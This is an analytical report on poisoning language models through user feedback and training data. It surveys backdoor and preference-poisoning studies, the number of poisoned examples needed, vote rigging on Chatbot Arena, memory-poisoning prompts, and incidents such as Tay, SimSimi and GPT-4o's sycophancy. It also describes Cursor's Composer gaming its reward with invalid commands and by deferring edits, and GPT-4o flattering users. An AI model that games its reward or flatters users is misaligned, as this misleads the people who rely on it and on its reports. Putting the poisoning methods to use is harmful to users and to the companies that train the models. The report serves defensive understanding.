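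Insecure code did carry over to open-ended requests, with only 200 poisoned examples. The model had probably seen both the safe and the unsafe version many times in pre-training, so the votes only had to make the unsafe one more likely. With the invented animal, the model had to stop denying that the animal existed and start volunteering details about it. This suggests that feedback from ordinary users changes how a model does familiar things more easily than it teaches the model new claims. The attack might work on a recommendation between two well-known products, though the experiment didn't include one.

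The DPO result is weaker still. At 11%, it is far below the 51% or 65% for KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. It shows that the problem isn't unique to KTO, but it gives little reason to think that a company using DPO would face the same danger from the same votes.

A model can learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test that used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to make two models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. After training, both models ranked the attacker's answer above the alternative on nearly all the poisoned pairs. But on new prompts, the Pythia model gave the attacker's kind of answer only 30% of the time, and the Qwen model only 7%. One possible explanation in the paper is that DPO works on relative preference and doesn't directly maximise the probability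 of the poisoned answer, as in the example above, where both answers became less likely.

### Attackers with more access

In supervised fine-tuning, someone who can add training examples writes both the prompts and the ideal answers. The attack in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) needed only around 100 such examples to make a model respond negatively to a chosen name or phrase. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker with less control, a paid rater who wrote prompts and chose between two answers that a model had already generated.

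This rater ended every dishonest prompt with a secret word and always chose the more harmful answer. The rater was trying to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If it worked, anyone who typed the secret word would get harmful answers, while other users would notice nothing.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Only 212 dishonest comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, were needed to reduce the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% on prompts with the secret word. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same, even with 10% of the data poisoned.

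The language model was much harder to change. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when about 5% of the comparisons (a little over 2,100) were dishonest. During this training, the language model writes its own answers, and the attacker can't label them. The corrupted reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the language model happens to produce one. Rando and Tramèr add that human raters often disagree, so a method that copes with honest disagreement may also tolerate some dishonesty.

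Other attacks are meant to cause subtler changes. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), researchers reversed selected comparisons to make a model's answers longer. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, without a secret trigger word. Their attacker wrote complete pairs of answers with the help of another language model and added them to two public datasets, one of which took its preferences from Reddit votes.

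The poisoned pairs amounted to between 1% and 5% of the original data. The company in this scenario then repeatedly generated 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained the language model on it. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset. In ten of the twelve positive cases, at least 95% of the model's answers mentioned the name favourably, even when it had nothing to do with the question. Users would notice this within minutes, so the model would work poorly as propaganda. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared in 3% of answers or fewer.

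*Best-of-Venom* also shows that the attack was more effective because it poisoned two stages of training. The poisoned answers were in both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data, so the language model learned to produce them and the reward model learned to favour them. When the researchers used an unpoisoned reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it selected few that contained the name unless most of the available answers did.

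In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison, covering 22 models and mostly using DPO. In one set of tests, they altered 3% of a public dataset so that models would mention a chosen name after an everyday trigger phrase. Averaged over four names, the increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. The increase also varied widely by name within a single model. For Mistral, it was 86 points for Starbucks and 4 for Tesla. A result from one model and one false claim is therefore a weak basis for predicting results with other models or claims.

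Fu and colleagues also compared preference-tuning methods on one model. An attack that lowered the quality of answers after a trigger had an average effect of 30 points with DPO and 23 with IPO, a variant less prone to overfitting. Another variant, designed to cope with noisy labels, did hardly better than plain DPO. It was designed for random errors, but an attacker's false labels all push the model in the same direction.

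In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and PPO when the attacker could also poison the fine-tuning data. They used models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and again planted a trigger for harmful answers. On the smallest model, reversing 2% of the preference pairs gave the attack a 100% success rate with DPO, while reversing 5% had almost no effect with PPO.

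DPO is therefore not a safe choice in general, despite its modest result in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues. The attacks differ in what the model has to learn. Sanderson and colleagues used the same trigger phrase in training and testing, whereas the voting attack had to carry over from an artificial prompt to a plain question, which is harder.

Poisoning only the fine-tuning data also failed, because a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning almost disappeared after DPO or PPO with honest preferences. But small amounts of poison at both stages reinforced each other. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked close to 100% of the time under DPO when 0.5% of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data (about 22 examples) and at most 1% of the preference pairs were poisoned. Under PPO, the backdoor worked only when both stages were poisoned. A company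 that fine-tunes on users' conversations and also trains on their votes gives the same people access to both stages, so testing each stage separately could make its model look safer than it is.

### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Suppose a company trains a model on a million ratings. If an attacker needs to supply 5% of them, that is 50,000 dishonest ratings. If 250 are enough however large the dataset is, one determined person could supply them, and having more honest users would not protect the company.

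The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included planted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked on every size of model with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

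Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Results for GPT-3.5-turbo were similar. Their experiments included no preference data. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

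Hillel and colleagues report a similar result for votes. With 200 poisoned examples in a set of 2,000, their model picked the fake financial news in 80.7% of multiple-choice questions. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, a poisoning ratio of 1%, it still did so in 73%. Halving the number of dishonest votes and cutting their share from 10% to 1% therefore lowered the rate by fewer than eight percentage points. These results come from multiple-choice tests, and it is still unknown how many votes would make the model produce fake news unprompted in open conversation.

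Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. With 3% of the data poisoned, they ran the language model through the prompts twice, so it saw more poisoned prompts in total than in a single pass at 5%. The backdoor appeared but was weaker than at 5%. The comparison isn't decisive, because seeing the same prompts again is not equivalent to seeing new ones.

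*PoisonBench* is sometimes useful for estimating how quickly an attack grows, but it can't settle this question. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a single dataset from 0.01% to 5%, so the number and the share rose together. They found a log-linear relationship between the share and how often the model mentioned the chosen name. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, they fitted:

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

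Here f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poisoned share, with 1% written as 0.01. Each extra percentage point in the poisoned share multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% at a share of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

In this case, Fu and colleagues' formula gives an increase of only a fifth of a percentage point for the first 1% of poisoned data, and most of the growth comes after 3%. That seems at odds with their conclusion from the relationship that even a little poisoned data can change behaviour dramatically. The formula is also only a rough guide, since the corresponding one for Trump gives an impossible frequency of 189% at a share of 3%.

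The conflicting findings make more sense in light of what the model learns about the attacker's subject from clean data. When honest and dishonest raters compare the same two answers, the share of dishonest votes determines which answer training favours. If ten of 100 raters dishonestly prefer the false answer, the average DPO loss is lowest when σ(β × gap) equals 0.1, where the gap is the false answer's log-ratio minus the true answer's. The gap is then negative, so training favours the true answer. With 50 dishonest votes out of 100, training favours neither answer.

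If the other 90 people rate recipes and holiday plans instead, nobody opposes the ten dishonest votes. Their effect then depends mainly on how many there are, and another 10,000 recipe ratings would do little to dilute it. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that the poisoned examples all push in one direction, while the ordinary feedback mostly concerns other matters and so doesn't cancel them.

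The experiments' designs fit this account. Souly and colleagues enlarged their fine-tuning sets with harmless requests, which had no bearing on whether the model should obey harmful ones. They kept the number of honest refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples, so they never tested what adding more opposing examples would do. Rando and Tramèr used a dataset in which raters had consistently chosen the more harmless answer, so nearly all the clean data opposed the attack. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by holding the number of dishonest votes fixed and adding honest votes on the same subject. If the explanation is right, an attacker would need fewer votes to mislead a model about an obscure company than about the US president.

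The choice of examples also matters, at least in fine-tuning. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), carefully selected sets of poisoned examples succeeded 62% to 88% of the time, depending on the goal, while random sets averaged 4% to 39%. Rando and Tramèr, however, gained little by poisoning only the most harmful conversations. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker may need to add many examples to a fixed preference dataset. A single threshold, whether 250 examples or 5%, is unlikely to hold for every attack.

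Size doesn't reliably protect a model either. Rando and Tramèr found the same threshold for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In *PoisonBench*, larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less so in the Yi-1.5 family. Mentions of the chosen names rose by an average of 54 points in the largest model tested, which had 32 billion parameters. Hillel and colleagues trained only 7-billion-parameter models, and nobody appears to have published a replication of their voting attack on a much larger one. Commercial models may also have safeguards that outsiders can't examine, so it isn't known how many votes it would take to change one.

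## Has feedback poisoning happened in real products?

Feedback poisoning has happened in real products, if simple chatbots count. Users taught one chatbot to insult schoolchildren, and spammers have repeatedly tried to mislead Gmail's filter. There is less evidence about large language models. In the best-documented case, users' votes helped to change ChatGPT noticeably, but nobody had organised the voting.

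### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist and politically inflammatory messages. By 25 March Microsoft had taken it offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Microsoft had fitted Tay with filters and stress-tested it on a small group of users. The Next Web (2016) noted that the company did not say what the vulnerability was.

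MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives the fullest account of the mechanism. In its account, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data. ATLAS identifies the attackers as users of the message board 4chan, who sent Tay racist and offensive language and used its "repeat after me" command, which made it repeat anything they typed. According to ATLAS, this skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay began to produce offensive language unprompted in conversations with innocent users.

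Tay's repetition of users' slurs is well documented. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that some users had abused Tay's "commenting skills" to get inappropriate responses (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). But repeating a slur on command requires no learning, so this part of the episode was not feedback poisoning but provoked offensive output in front of a very large audience.

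The evidence that Tay learned from the abuse is weaker. eWeek also reports that Tay went from parroting users to generating offensive posts of its own, but a chatbot can do that without retraining when it replies to an abusive message. One Twitter user complained that Tay had gone from calling humans "super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours, but that could reflect a change in the people talking to Tay rather than in Tay itself. Better evidence would be an offensive reply to a harmless message, along with some sign that Tay would have answered differently the day before, but ATLAS gives no such example.

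Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and said this would make the experience more personalised "for you". This could equally mean that Tay remembered each user or that conversations trained it for everyone. Tay may well have learned some of its language from the attackers, but Microsoft never published enough to confirm it, so the case doesn't prove that trolls can retrain a chatbot in a day.

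### SimSimi

SimSimi, a chatbot app from the South Korean company ISMaker, is a clearer case. The BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* explains that the app's "teach" function let any user enter a phrase and choose SimSimi's reply when someone else typed it. The app stored these exchanges in a database and searched it for a suitable reply to each new message. In its Windows app store description, quoted in The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017), ISMaker warned that SimSimi's remarks were "totally taught by users" and that some abusers were making it "say nasty words".

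By March 2017 SimSimi was the most downloaded app in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*. Users attached anonymous insults, threats and sexual comments to the names of people they knew, and anyone who typed a name could read them. One mother told TheJournal.ie (2017) that she had found "vile, vile comments" under her teenage daughter's name, although the girl had never downloaded the app. When she complained, the company told her to wait 15 days for it to act. Users could delete a limited number of replies themselves and had to pay $1 for each one after that.

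Schools wrote to parents, and campaigners collected 5,000 signatures. On 29 March the company suspended SimSimi in Ireland, where the app then answered every message with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while". Thailand had banned the app in 2012, after users taught it to insult the country's political leaders.

SimSimi stored replies whole, so a single malicious entry could be enough to poison it, whereas poisoning a language model takes many votes. Few people had taught SimSimi anything kind about a particular Irish teenager, so there was little honest material to offset the abuse. Language-model feedback about private individuals may likewise include few honest votes to offset the dishonest ones.

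### False reports to Gmail

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter for profit. Google trains the filter partly on users' reports of its mistakes. *Attacks against machine learning*, by Google's Elie Bursztein (2018), describes how advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping the retrained filter would let more spam through. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but does not report whether any succeeded.

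Someone who wanted to poison a chatbot could use the same resources. Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, which exist largely because companies limit how much each account can do. An attacker who needs several thousand votes could buy the accounts to cast them. Others would do it without being paid. In 2017 a group of 4chan users gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to push it down the rankings in Apple's and Google's stores.

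Poisoning a language model is technically harder than poisoning a spam filter. Gmail's filter assigns one of two labels, and each false report pushes it directly toward the wrong one. To poison a chatbot, an attacker has to train it to produce a particular kind of text in answer to questions the attacker can't fully predict. Spammers can also easily check their progress by emailing their own accounts and counting how many messages reach the inbox, but someone who votes for a falsehood in a chatbot may wait months for the next version and still not know whether the votes had any effect.

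Attackers may have tried to mislead malware detection as well. In a 2020 incident that ATLAS lists as poisoning, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a large number of near-identical ransomware samples on a virus-sharing platform. Someone had used a tool to generate them by mutating one file. Some of the samples would not run but still counted as part of the same ransomware family. The uploader's purpose is unknown.

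### BlenderBot 3's users

Meta publicly tested learning from strangers in August 2022, when it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a website open to adults in the United States and asked them to rate its messages. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that Meta would train on the results in large batches and would not update the model during conversations, so even a coordinated attack could not have changed it overnight.

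Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed 60,128 of them (26%) as adversarial, meaning that a safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages. They estimated that around 30% of participants were adversarial.

The threshold was low, since two flagged messages were enough and the average conversation had 23. The filter also scored only 51 out of 100 on a sample of messages from the website, using a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly flagged messages, though the sample overrepresented the filter's failures. The 26% is therefore a rough estimate of how many conversations were offensive and a poor estimate of how many people voted dishonestly.

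To check the votes, the researchers paid raters to judge some of the same chatbot messages independently of the users. The table gives the share of messages these raters considered good.

| User's verdict on the chatbot's message | Rated good, standard conversations | Rated good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
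| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 71.1% | 65.9% |

The messages that abusive users liked were slightly better than the ones they ignored, which suggests that they weren't mostly voting for bad messages. Their dislikes were informative too, although "inappropriate" was less reliable from them than from other users. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine. These users also voted less, liking 1.5% of the chatbot's messages compared with 2.6% in standard conversations.

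A person who swears at a chatbot may still press the thumbs-down button honestly. Someone who wanted to poison the model unnoticed would chat politely, and the safety filter would put that conversation in the standard group. The study can't show how many people did this.

Users' messages were worse training material than their votes. When Meta trained a smaller version of BlenderBot to imitate all of users' messages, the share of its replies that a reward model scored as good fell from about 83% to 79%. This drop could have happened without malice, since paid raters considered only 66% of users' messages good, compared with 83% of the chatbot's. Training on the chatbot's past replies, which the reward model had sorted into good and bad, raised the share to 90%. The finished successor, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3% for its predecessor. The public's contributions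 improved the chatbot overall, but only after Meta did a good deal of work to sort them.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Users soon found the updated model absurdly flattering. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

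OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that the update had combined a new reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and noted that users' votes can favour more agreeable answers.

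An example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose an honest criticism of someone's business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the criticism scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it. Only the weighting has changed, so each signal may still look sensible when the company tests it separately.

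OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small user trial, in which people seemed to like it. One of the measures in that trial was thumbs votes, the same kind of feedback that had helped to distort the model, so a good score was to be expected.

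Nobody appears to have attacked GPT-4o. Millions of people upvoted answers they enjoyed, and their votes shared a bias. The episode establishes that thumbs data reached the training of a mass-market model and probably changed its behaviour, which outsiders could previously only suspect, but not that a small group could do the same. OpenAI gave neither the number of votes nor their weight in training, and it blamed the model's flattery on a combination of changes. Flattery also appeals to users of every kind, whereas an attacker's falsehood would have to influence the model without other users' votes.

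*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* reprints a response from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. Lowe believed this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. The company's first account is less clear on this, because it describes thumbs votes as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

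### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer. A high rank is valuable publicity for the company that built the model, so the company has a reason to cheat.

The models' anonymity, which is supposed to prevent this, offers little protection. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained simple programs to recognise a model by the words in its answers. With well-chosen prompts, the programs identified most models with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker could then vote for one model whenever it appeared and skip the other pairs.

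The researchers tested this on a simulated copy of the ranking. Moving a Gemini model from second place to first took 696 dishonest votes, but the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast them because the site rarely chose that model. At 20 seconds per prompt, that would take one person 250 hours, so a real attacker would need a script and a way around the site's limits on automated visitors.

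Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way for an attacker to use nearly every prompt to raise a favourite model's rank. The Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which links all the models through their wins and losses. A vote against the model one place above the favourite helps the favourite overtake it. A vote for a model that the favourite has often beaten also helps, because those past wins now count as wins over a stronger opponent. In a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. With about 27,000 new votes, rigging lifted one small Microsoft model by 15 places, compared with one place under honest voting.

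An attacker who can't identify the models may still do damage. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which a model moved by up to five places when 10% of the votes were malicious or careless.

All of these attacks took place on copies of the data. When Huang and colleagues published their results in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking. They already had some protection against bots and were adding more.

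A rigged ranking misleads people who are choosing a model, but it doesn't change the models. The votes become a poisoning risk if a company also trains on them. The Arena has made its past votes public, and DPO and reward models are trained on this kind of comparison between two answers. Training on rigged votes would push a model toward the style of whichever model the attacker was promoting. That is probably less harmful than a planted falsehood, but the company would have no obvious way to tell this bias from the public's real preferences.

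### Who trains on users now, and how often?

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the model's first year, or one every two to three months. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, described that pace as normal for the industry, but it updates its own models much more often.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

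Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. It tests each new version before release. In one comparison, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

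These users don't have to press a rating button, because accepting a line of code is itself a vote. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one loses 0.25, so that the model learns to show a suggestion only if people would accept it at least a quarter of the time. One dishonest acceptance therefore cancels three honest rejections:

0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0

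Thousands of honest programmers would outvote an attacker on common code. But for an obscure software library with few users, a few fake accounts might be enough to keep a model suggesting insecure code, if it already did so sometimes. Nobody has reported such an attack on Cursor, and its real reward is more complicated. However, when Hillel and colleagues tested poisoned votes, insecure code was the only falsified behaviour that carried over to open-ended requests.

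Fast retraining lets an attacker find out within hours whether a campaign is working. But honest users start rejecting the bad suggestions just as quickly, and those rejections enter the next round of training.

Cursor's training reward has already produced unwanted behaviour in Composer, though no user tried to cause it. The company at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because they never reduced its reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions and put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Monitoring caught this second problem before editing rates collapsed.

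GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has moved in the same direction with its coding assistant, Copilot. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from people on its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans for training unless they opt out. The data includes prompts, Copilot's output, code snippets and users' feedback, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub excludes its business customers' data. It also promises not to train on code stored in private repositories, but *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says the promise doesn't cover what passes through Copilot while someone is working in one.

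The exclusion protects companies' secrets, but it gives them less protection from poisoning. Anyone can open a free account, so the data GitHub does use comes from the accounts an attacker could most easily create in bulk. A business customer whose code never enters training may still use a model trained on data from those accounts.

Anthropic also trains on chats and coding sessions unless users opt out, according to a summary in FeedBagel's *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy*. Knowing that a company may train on conversations isn't enough to tell which ones it selects, whether it uses the ratings, or how much weight it gives those ratings.

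### Has anyone poisoned a current chatbot?

None of these cases is a confirmed malicious poisoning of a current major chatbot through its feedback. Marchal and colleagues also found none among the reported misuse cases they collected up to March 2024.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that feedback poisoning hasn't happened. Outsiders can't see a company's votes or training data, so only the company could confirm an attack, and it might prefer not to publicise one. A successful attack might also look like an ordinary mistake. If a chatbot recommended a second-rate accounting program, most users would assume that its training data contained too many advertisements. OpenAI needed several days to explain GPT-4o's flattery, even though the flattery was obvious to the public and the company had access to every record. A slight bias about one small company could persist much longer.

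People who poison feedback would have little reason to talk about it either. Unlike Tay's abusers, who wanted an audience, Gmail's spammers just wanted their messages to get through, and the public knows about their false reports mainly because a Google employee described them.

There are also reasons to think that such attacks are rare. An attacker doesn't know which votes a company will use, and experiments suggest that new false claims planted through feedback seldom appear in answers to ordinary questions. For many purposes it would be easier to publish misleading web pages for chatbots to find when they search.

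How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely the public would be to hear of an attack. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that at least one major chatbot has been poisoned this way. If such an attack had only a 10% chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 28%:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 0.278

If attacks had an 80% chance of becoming public, the same lack of reports would lower the estimate to 8%. Outsiders can't see training data or voting records, so the earlier figure is probably closer to the truth.

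## How does poisoning differ from one-off misuse?

One-off misuse and feedback poisoning can begin the same way, with a user coaxing a chatbot into a false statement. In one-off misuse, the user might take a screenshot and leave, and the model stays as it was. Poisoning occurs when the user gives the statement a thumbs up and the company trains on that vote, so the next version may repeat the statement to other people.

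| | One-off misuse | Feedback poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the effect last? | Until the session ends, though copies of the text may survive | Until the company replaces the affected version or trains the behaviour away |
| Who receives the output? | The abuser, and anyone the abuser shows it to | Anyone who asks about the subject |
| When does the effect appear? | Within seconds | After the next round of training, which may be hours or months away |
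| Does a single message look abusive? | Often, if the user wants offensive text; seldom, if the user wants spam | Seldom |
| Can the company trace the culprit? | Usually, at least to an account | Only if it can connect the bad answers to particular votes |
| What does repair take? | Blocking the account | Finding the bad data, then retraining or restoring an earlier version |

A poisoned message can look harmless. In the voting attack that Hillel and colleagues tested, the prompt asked the model to flip a coin and give one sentence for heads and another for tails, and the attacker then voted on the answer. The researchers call such feedback "malicious but protocol-compliant" because the attacker uses the buttons as the company intended. A moderator who saw 200 coin flips about the same invented animal would probably become suspicious, but an attacker can easily vary the wording, and in the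 experiments a mixture of wordings worked at least as well as a single one.

Requests for spam can look as harmless as poisoned feedback, and AkiraBot's did. A company that checks messages one at a time will therefore miss much one-off misuse as well as poisoning.

The delay before poisoning takes effect helps both the company and the attacker. A company that trains every few months has that long to inspect the votes before they can do any harm, whereas an abusive answer reaches the user at once. But if the company misses the poisoned votes, they may be hard to trace by the time someone notices a bad answer. The attacker may have abandoned the accounts, the company will have changed many other things in the same update, and the model's parameters don't record which votes changed them. Investigators would have to work backwards from the subject of the bad answers to the votes on that subject,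 and then to the accounts that cast them.

Repair is quickest when the fault is recent and obvious. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but it knew which update had caused the flattery. A company that discovers a slight bias towards one accounting program might not know which of its last five versions introduced it, and restoring an older version would discard every improvement since. The company would also have to remove the dishonest votes from its records, or the next round of training could bring the bias back.

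### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show what the comparison depends on. Suppose someone gets 200 bad outputs in an evening, one from each of 200 abusive sessions.

Someone else spends the evening casting 200 dishonest votes on one topic. There is a 10% chance that the votes change the next version of the model. If they do, 20% of its answers on the topic will be bad, users will ask about the topic 5,000 times a day, and the company will take 30 days to fix the problem. The expected number of bad answers is:

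0.10 × 5,000 × 0.20 × 30 = 3,000

By this measure, the votes do 15 times as much damage as the sessions on average. However, about nine in ten attempts at poisoning by votes have no effect, while the remaining one causes 30,000 bad answers. A company that has seen several attempts fail could therefore easily underestimate the risk.

The result also depends on four guesses. The table shows how low each guess would have to be, if the other three stayed the same, for the votes to do no more damage than the sessions.

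| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which both cause 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the votes take effect | 10% | 0.67% |
| Questions on the topic per day | 5,000 | 333 |
| Share of bad answers | 20% | 1.3% |
| Days until the company fixes it | 30 | 2 |

If all four guesses are twice too high, the expected number drops to 188, and the abusive sessions come out worse. If only one guess is wrong, it would have to be off by more than a factor of 15 to reverse the result.

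The guesses aren't independent either. A few hundred votes have the best chance of working on an obscure subject, where there are few honest votes to outweigh them, but few people ask about such subjects. If users ask about a small company ten times a day, even an attack that is certain to succeed produces only 60 bad answers a month. Those 60 could still ruin the company if they all went to people about to hire it.

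The example's figure of 3,000 is probably far too high for new factual claims, since the falsehoods that Hillel and colleagues planted with votes didn't carry over to open-ended questions. Insecure code did carry over, at a rate well above 20%, so the example may be too cautious for familiar behaviour of that kind.

The calculation also assumes that each bad output has one reader and that all bad outputs are equally harmful. If the first abuser posts the 200 outputs online and each finds 15 readers, the totals are the same. Two hundred sexual images of a real child are also much worse than 3,000 recommendations of a mediocre printer, a difference that no calculation of this kind can measure.

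### From one conversation to the model's weights

A falsehood can persist in an AI product in one conversation, in a user's saved memory, in a document or web page that the model retrieves, or in the model's weights. Removing it generally gets harder in that order.

In a single conversation, a falsehood is part of the text the model reads before each reply, so it can distort every later answer in that conversation. It disappears when the user starts a new one. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks that also lists Tay, distinguishes this from adding instructions to an assistant's memory.

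An assistant's memory feature keeps facts about a user from one conversation to the next, such as a preference for short answers. Microsoft (2026) found businesses trying to plant advertisements in this memory. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the prompt contained a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company "as a trusted source for citations", or something similar. If the assistant complied, the instruction could influence its recommendations weeks later.

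Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in links that passed through email. All the companies were legitimate businesses, in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. They needed little skill, because anyone can download ready-made code for the buttons, which its promoters advertise as a "growth hack".

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported cases in its own Copilot. The count also covers only links in email, so it probably misses most of the buttons people click on websites.

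A poisoned memory affects only one user, but a button that many people click can poison each of their memories. The user is the victim here, and the culprit is unusually easy to identify because the prompt has to name the company it promotes. The damage is also easy to repair, since most assistants let users read their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but someone who clicked a button weeks ago has little reason to look.

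An assistant that uses retrieval searches the web or a collection of documents and writes its answer from what it finds. One false page can therefore affect everyone whose question retrieves it, without any retraining. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, September 2026) reported an FBI allegation that an Oregon man had used Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, to pass himself off as an American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

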